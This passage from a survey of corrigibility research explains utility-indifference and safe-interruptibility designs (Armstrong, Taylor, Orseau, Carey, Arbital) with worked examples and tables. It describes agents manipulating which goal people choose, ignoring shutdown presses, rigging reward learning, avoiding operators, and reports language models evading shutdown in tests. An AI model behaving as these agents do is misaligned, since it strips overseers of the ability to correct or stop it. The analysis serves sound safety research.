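Armstrong sees nothing wrong with where the agent ends up. If it had really raised u to 1 and the chance of people choosing u had fallen to 0.1 for some unrelated reason, that would be a good result and deserve a score of 0.75. The problem is which worlds switched between u and v. The manipulation moves worlds from u to v where the ticket loses, and from v to u where it wins. Losing is much more common, so most of the movement is towards v. Restoring the odds reverses only the net movement, and the agent gains from the difference.

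Stratified indifference reverses each movement separately. The agent evaluates each world by the goal people would have chosen there if it had taken its default action, regardless of what they actually choose.

| Goal people would have chosen | Ticket | Chance | Score by default | Score after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | wins | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| u | loses | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| v | wins | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
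| v | loses | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected total | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Only the third row changes. In that row, people would have chosen v, and the agent would have spent its winnings on v. After the manipulation, people choose u, the agent spends its winnings on u, and v stays at 0.5. The manipulation therefore scores slightly less than doing nothing, so the agent doesn't interfere with people's choice.

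Armstrong admits this has drawbacks. The agent is not reflectively stable, meaning it would want to change its own design, though further compensation could prevent this. It doesn't care what people actually choose, as long as it can control what its future self does. It therefore has no particular wish to preserve the mechanism people use to set its goal, and would be content to find out in some other way what they would have chosen.

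This is a serious drawback for a shutdown button. Taylor suggested in the comments that the agent is really trying to work out whether people are "patient" or "impatient", where impatient people would have switched off even an agent that did nothing. If it concludes that they are patient, it ignores the shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed with this description. Taylor also asked whether people would ever shut down an agent that takes no action, because if they wouldn't, the chance of a shutdown in the comparison case is close to zero. People usually press the button because of something the agent has done, and this agent would ignore those presses. Stratified indifference protects people's choice from manipulation but does not meet condition 1, which even the fixed reward for shutting down could meet.

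### Armstrong's list of designs

Armstrong's survey of the proposals, *All the indifference designs*, separates the comparison case from several other choices. A designer can make the agent indifferent to changes in the chance of a press, or penalise it for causing large changes. The designer also has to decide whether to fix the default chance of a press at the start or update it as evidence comes in. Armstrong prefers to update it, but only on the agent's observations, not its actions.

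The comparison case favoured in the survey is "weight translation". Suppose v has a default weight of 0.5, and the agent's action will change it to either 1 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average has risen to 0.8, so the design subtracts 0.3 from both figures, leaving 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5 again. Larger shifts can produce invalid weights. If the weight had a three in four chance of becoming 1 and otherwise became 0.2, the average would still be 0.8, but subtracting 0.3 from 0.2 would give −0.1, which can't be a probability. In such cases, Armstrong's preferred version requires only that the average equal the default. An alternative treats the weights as extra rewards, which may be negative or larger than 1, but this produces some strange mixtures of goals.

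| Comparison case | Armstrong's name for it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds without a press, or cases with fixed weights | Evidential | The agent matches presses to bad luck |
| A press whose signal fails | Causal | It accepts ruinous bets and has reason to stop people resisting after a failure |
| The default odds of each goal | Weight translation | Restoring only the overall odds rewards the lottery manipulation |

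The lottery is a reason to be cautious about weight translation, because restoring the odds there gave the manipulation a score of 0.75. Weight translation is more precise, since it corrects the weights after each observation, but a correction that is right only on average can still hide shifts in opposite directions.

### A rediscovery on LessWrong

The argument resumed when Raemon (2025) posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* on LessWrong, a set of excerpts from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the excerpts, Yudkowsky and Soares reject an unnamed "clever idea" for switching an agent between two utility functions, because it amounts to the agent believing that nobody can ever press the button. The idea has the same fault as the 2015 formula, since it gives the agent a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button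 after each setback, so that setbacks and presses go together.

A commenter proposed what seemed to be a solution, then learned that it was very close to Armstrong's method combined with a known fix for the problem of managing the news. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If anyone presses it, a device estimates how long each journey would take from Bob's current position and adjusts his pay by the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. The estimates use the latest traffic, so Bob gains nothing by having the button pressed when traffic on the way to the bridge gets worse.

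This resembles Armstrong's first answer to Taylor, in which the compensation depends on what has already happened. It also handles the coin example. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has landed tails, so the agent gets only the 0 that tails was worth, and building the arm is worth no more than watching.

Taylor's sleeping agent shows where this can fail. Suppose the walk to the bridge takes 20 minutes if the road is clear and 60 if it is blocked, with equal chances, and neither Bob nor the device knows which. A friend of Bob's does know, and presses the button only if the road is blocked. The device then pays Bob as if he had a 40-minute walk. On average he earns as much as if the walk took 30 minutes, instead of the 40 it would average without the friend's help. The commenter suggests that an actuary could remove this advantage by calculating the payment afterwards, knowing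 everything that happened. But the actuary would still have to decide what would have happened without the change of destination, and whether that includes Alice's reaction to a button that didn't work.

The commenter thought that the method fully solves the "narrow problem" of switching goals, and wondered why the book treats it as open. One reason is that Yudkowsky and Soares also want the agent to keep its goal-switching code and install the same button in any robots it builds, which is condition 4 again. The commenter also points out that Bob wouldn't spend even one extra minute on a route that passes near both destinations. *Corrigibility thoughts I* notes that, before the change, indifferent agents don't care about the goals they might have later.

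The wider discussion did not reach agreement. One participant pointed to a proposal by John Wentworth that, like Taylor's, uses interventions on the button rather than conditional probabilities. Others objected to concluding from the failures that the problem is hard. They argued that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, so its failure to find a solution is weak evidence. One objector would have expected such a strong conclusion to be based on something like twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way.

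Koen Holtman, commenting on another author's draft, described the 2015 formula as a failed attempt but called a 2017 design by Armstrong and co-authors correct. In *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, another LessWrong user independently came up with an agent that ignores a hand moving towards its button and switches off only once the button goes down. A reader replied that an earlier post had already discussed this solution and its problems. This agent makes no serious effort to press its button, but it won't avoid stepping on the button if somebody leaves it on the floor.

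## Agents that learn their goal or are interrupted while learning

In the designs so far, the programmers write both u and v in advance. A value learner has to learn its goal from evidence, such as people's answers to its questions, and it usually has to act before it has finished learning. It therefore has some goal while it is learning, which can give it a reason to prefer learning one goal over another. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent with a good model of people could direct its questions to whoever will give the convenient answer, ask when people are tired, or ask leading questions.

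### Cake or death

Armstrong's example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns equal probability to two goals, maximising cakes and maximising deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The value of asking depends on which goal the agent uses to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. If it uses its present, undecided goal, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing the deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask. If it uses the goal it will have after hearing the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks.

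Judging later actions by later goals isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, and not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent's goal changes only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easy option, it would give something up to ask.

Armstrong's remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", is a rule that no action may change the expected probability that a given goal is correct. Beliefs about facts already work like this, since someone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. An answer can still move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value cakes.

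An agent can obey this rule and still refuse to learn its goal. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Cake and death are equally likely to be right, so it expects a value of 1.5 from making three of the easier one. A reliable source then offers to tell it whether the right goal is the easier or the harder one, and the agent knows the answer will be "the harder one". If it listened, it would make one of the harder thing, which is worth only 1, so it refuses. The agent still obeys the rule, because cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to cover probabilities conditional on any fact, such as cakes being easy to make.

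Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, and suspected it might be too strict to be useful. The paper's working design uses the compensating term instead. That agent doesn't resist the goal changes its program allows, but it also has no incentive to learn its goal.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the first rule to events in general. An event is riggable if, at some point, the agent's later behaviour can change the event's expected probability, and unriggable otherwise. An agent whose reward depends on a riggable event has a reason to rig it.

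In their example, a robot works at the door of a concert where half of the people are old enough to drink. Two in three people look their age (adult or minor). The robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which loses it 1. Human staff then check one person in a hundred, correct any mistake and penalize the robot by 1 for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it gives to someone without.

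Asking for ID loses as much as a drink earns, so the robot does better to judge by appearance. If it gives wristbands to everyone who looks adult, half of the people get one, and drinks bring in an average of 1/2 per person. The robot is wrong about one person in three, and staff catch one mistake in a hundred, so the caught mistakes subtract 1/300, leaving 149/300 per person.

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, half of them go to minors, and staff catch one person in 200. The robot pays the fine for that person and sells a drink to each of the other 199, so it earns an average of 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 per person, nearly twice what it would earn if it took age into account.

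The first repair bases the reward on a default policy, a fixed way of behaving that the robot need not follow. The robot now gains 1 for serving a drink if the customer would have had a wristband had the robot always checked ID, and loses 1 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on whether the customer is an adult, which the robot can't change, so giving out extra wristbands only adds fines.

The second repair counts a drink only if the customer was one of the few that staff happened to check. The drink then earns 1 for an adult and loses 1 for a minor. Checked customers always end up with the right wristbands, whatever the robot did at the door, so the robot again gains nothing by giving out more wristbands.

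| What a drink's reward depends on | Wristbands for those who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The actual wristband | 149/300 | 297/300 |
| What the default policy would have led to | 50/300 | 49/300 |
| The rare human checks | 0.5/300 | 0 |

The repairs make the robot behave differently at the bar. With the first, it serves anyone it believes to be an adult and treats the wristband as at most a clue. If staff took a wristband away from an adult who was starting fights, the robot would keep serving that person. So Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this method is no use when people want to control the agent through the event itself.

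The second repair lets people keep that control. Unless the robot has just paid a fine, it can't tell whether staff checked a customer. But it knows that the wristband is right if they did and that the drink doesn't count otherwise, so it goes by the wristband. This works only if the robot can't influence the checks and can never be sure that one didn't happen. The robot also plans as if staff checked everybody, so it shares the weakness of Armstrong's earlier agents, which would accept ruinous bets on a rare event.

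### When people react to the agent

The first repair is more worrying with a shutdown button than with drinks because, like stratified indifference, it leads the agent to ignore the overseers Taylor called patient. These overseers press the button when they see the agent doing damage, but would have left it running if it had been idle.

Armstrong's reply to Taylor linked to *Simplified explanation of stratification*, in which people have written the agent's true goal on a piece of paper that the agent will read in an hour. An agent that maximises whatever goal is on the paper by then will overwrite it with an easier one. If the agent instead maximises the goal that would have been on the paper had the agent done nothing, it gains nothing by overwriting the paper. It also accepts a new goal if people change their minds for reasons of their own, but keeps the old one if they rewrite the paper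 because they have seen the agent behave badly.

Armstrong had no solution to this. The agent would have to distinguish people learning from its behaviour, which is legitimate, from people being manipulated by it, and Armstrong thought that a causal diagram probably couldn't separate the two. One reader suggested that when people's opinions about the right goal are already converging on an answer, the agent teaches them if it gets them there sooner and manipulates them otherwise. After talking to Armstrong, the reader realised that Armstrong also had in mind cases where the agent changes the answer itself for the better, but the reader was not sure that this was desirable.

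### Learning that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong also tried to keep the agent responsive to what people actually choose. *The best value indifference method (so far)* describes weight translation, the correction that keeps the average odds of each goal at their default. The agent can still learn, and its bets are accurate. Armstrong wrote that weight translation doesn't have the problem with lotteries.

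That is nearly true of the lottery in the last section, where the agent arranges for people to choose u only if its ticket wins. The ticket wins one time in ten, and u then gets a weight of 1. To keep the average at 0.5, u must have a weight of 4/9 when the ticket loses. The manipulation scores 0.35, far below the 0.75 it scored under the cruder correction, but still above the 0.325 for leaving people alone. The weight of u is right on average but still depends on the ticket, and the strengthened rule of 2015 was meant to remove that dependence.

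*Uninfluenceable agents* defines a learning process as uninfluenceable if its outcome depends only on some fact about the world that the agent can't control. A process can be unriggable without meeting this condition. Suppose an agent can wait for a person to confirm its goal, or toss a coin and adopt the result. If the person is equally likely to choose either of two goals, tossing the coin doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But the agent may prefer the coin because it is quicker, and then it learns nothing about what the person wants.

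*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker case. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent is to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the learning process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

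The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10 under the banker goal, or a doctor, which is worth 1 under the doctor goal. The first answer determines the child's goal. In the simulated version, an agent on a small grid has money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, the father one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent weights the two goals equally. The mother's answer counts as correct, and the experiment compares this agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

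| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

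The first two cases are riggable. In the first, the agent goes to collect an answer it already knows, although going straight to the money would be better under both goals. In the second, it avoids asking a question because it already knows the answer. The third case is unriggable, but the agent can still choose its teacher for convenience. The process is uninfluenceable only if the parents always agree, and in that case the two agents behave identically.

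Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every goal it might learn. With a riggable process, there is always some way of relabelling the goals that makes the agent accept such a loss. They also prove that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the equivalent process may learn peculiar goals. In the third case above, when both parents say "banker", the equivalent goal is one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal.

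The more serious difficulty is the paper's conclusion that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers have to settle beforehand what counts as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. But people want a corrigible agent because they may have got such things wrong.

CIRL and related methods assume that people's values are already facts about the world, so an agent can learn them as it would learn history. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable agents*, Taylor thought this plausible for narrow values, such as wanting to have a nice time now or to stay in control of one's machines. Preferences about the distant future probably don't yet exist in enough detail, because people would have to work them out by reflection. An agent that learns such preferences has to interpret people, and its own behaviour can affect the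 interpretation. Armstrong thought CIRL avoided this problem in principle but not in practice.

### The agent that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, an agent that learns honestly obeys a request to stop because the request is evidence of what people want. Once the agent has learned everything it can from people, the request gives it no new information, and it no longer has this reason to obey. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the approach. The post sums up the argument with an AI that sets out to serve human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, uncertain only about which colour that is.

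If the agent has learned the right goal, it doesn't matter that it stops listening. The danger is that the right goal was never among those it considered, or that the programmers made some other mistake. Carey illustrates such a mistake with a small game in which a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky option's value. In one case in ten, the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the robot treats −50 as 54.

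The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person advises, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most anyone can gain in a game is 2. Letting the robot decide whether to obey a shutdown command doesn't help, because it still prefers to carry on. If the programmers hard-code it to obey, the person can gain 0.9 on average, but this fails if the robot can avoid the place where the command works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the program rather than on the whole account of what people might value.

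Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that if an agent knows its goal depends on its programmers, the quickest way to learn the goal may be to take the programmers apart and examine them. Adding more ordinary uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the agent averages over the possibilities and chooses the action with the best average result. The hard problem is to build an agent that shares its programmers' view that it is unfinished, may be wrong in ways its own calculations don't cover, and needs correction from outside.

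The hope is that this attitude has a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, so aliens building an AI would want the same thing. Arbital suggests that the agent could imagine building its own AI while prone to errors, and ask how it would want that AI to behave. But this is only an informal description, and it is hard to see how to test whether an agent trained to think this way would still do so as it became more capable. Arbital therefore recommends keeping the suspend button and treating the general attitude as a second line of defence.

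A reader asked whether an agent would still take its programmers apart if it thought most outcomes were probably worth minus a billion. Such an agent might take only small steps until it knew more. That would delay the problem, but the original objection applies again once the agent has learned enough to stop being cautious.

### Interruptions during learning

An agent with a fixed and correct goal can also learn to avoid its operators. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The robot learns that going out brings less reward on average and stays indoors, although nobody meant the interruptions to be part of the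 task.

They first redefine an interruption as the operator temporarily replacing the robot's way of choosing actions, rather than acting on the robot from outside. The robot then walks back in as if it had decided to. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own choices come ever closer to those that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods both keep a table of estimates, Q, for the value of each action in each situation. After every step they move the relevant estimate towards a target, where r is the reward just received and γ is a discount on later rewards:

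- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next).

Suppose an operator always makes a robot step back when it comes near a certain ledge. Sarsa includes the forced step in its estimate, so the robot learns to assign a lower value to approaching the ledge. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available next action, even if the operator forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is not but becomes so after a simple change. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the change as a compensating term, which replaces the value of the forced action with that of the action the agent would have chosen. This term is always zero for Q-learning.

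The proof for Q-learning needs several assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent's estimates change by smaller and smaller amounts, but not so small that learning stops early.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its own choices become less and less random.
- An interruption doesn't always take effect at first, but the chance that it does rises towards certainty.

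The last assumption is needed because an agent that always had to turn back at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it. In practice, this means the button sometimes fails early in training, when the agent knows least. The first assumption rules out irreversible damage, including permanent destruction of the button.

The result also depends on the agent not planning for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which the best course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if the agent is interrupted at least half of the time. Another course, on which it is never interrupted, is worth 1.8. An agent that plans for interruptions chooses the second course and so avoids its operators. Less capable agents can have this problem too, but not every capable agent does. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an ideal learner, too powerful for any computer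 to run, can be made safely interruptible in environments that are computable and deterministic.

MIRI welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). The work solves a different problem from the 2015 paper, though, because it assumes the operator has given the agent the correct reward. Interruptions protect the agent and its surroundings while it learns its job, and the agent is supposed to learn nothing from them. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent will get steadily better at pursuing it between interruptions.

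In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, some language models got around shutdown during a task, after their training had ended. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that such results have explanations other than a general tendency of intelligent systems to resist correction.
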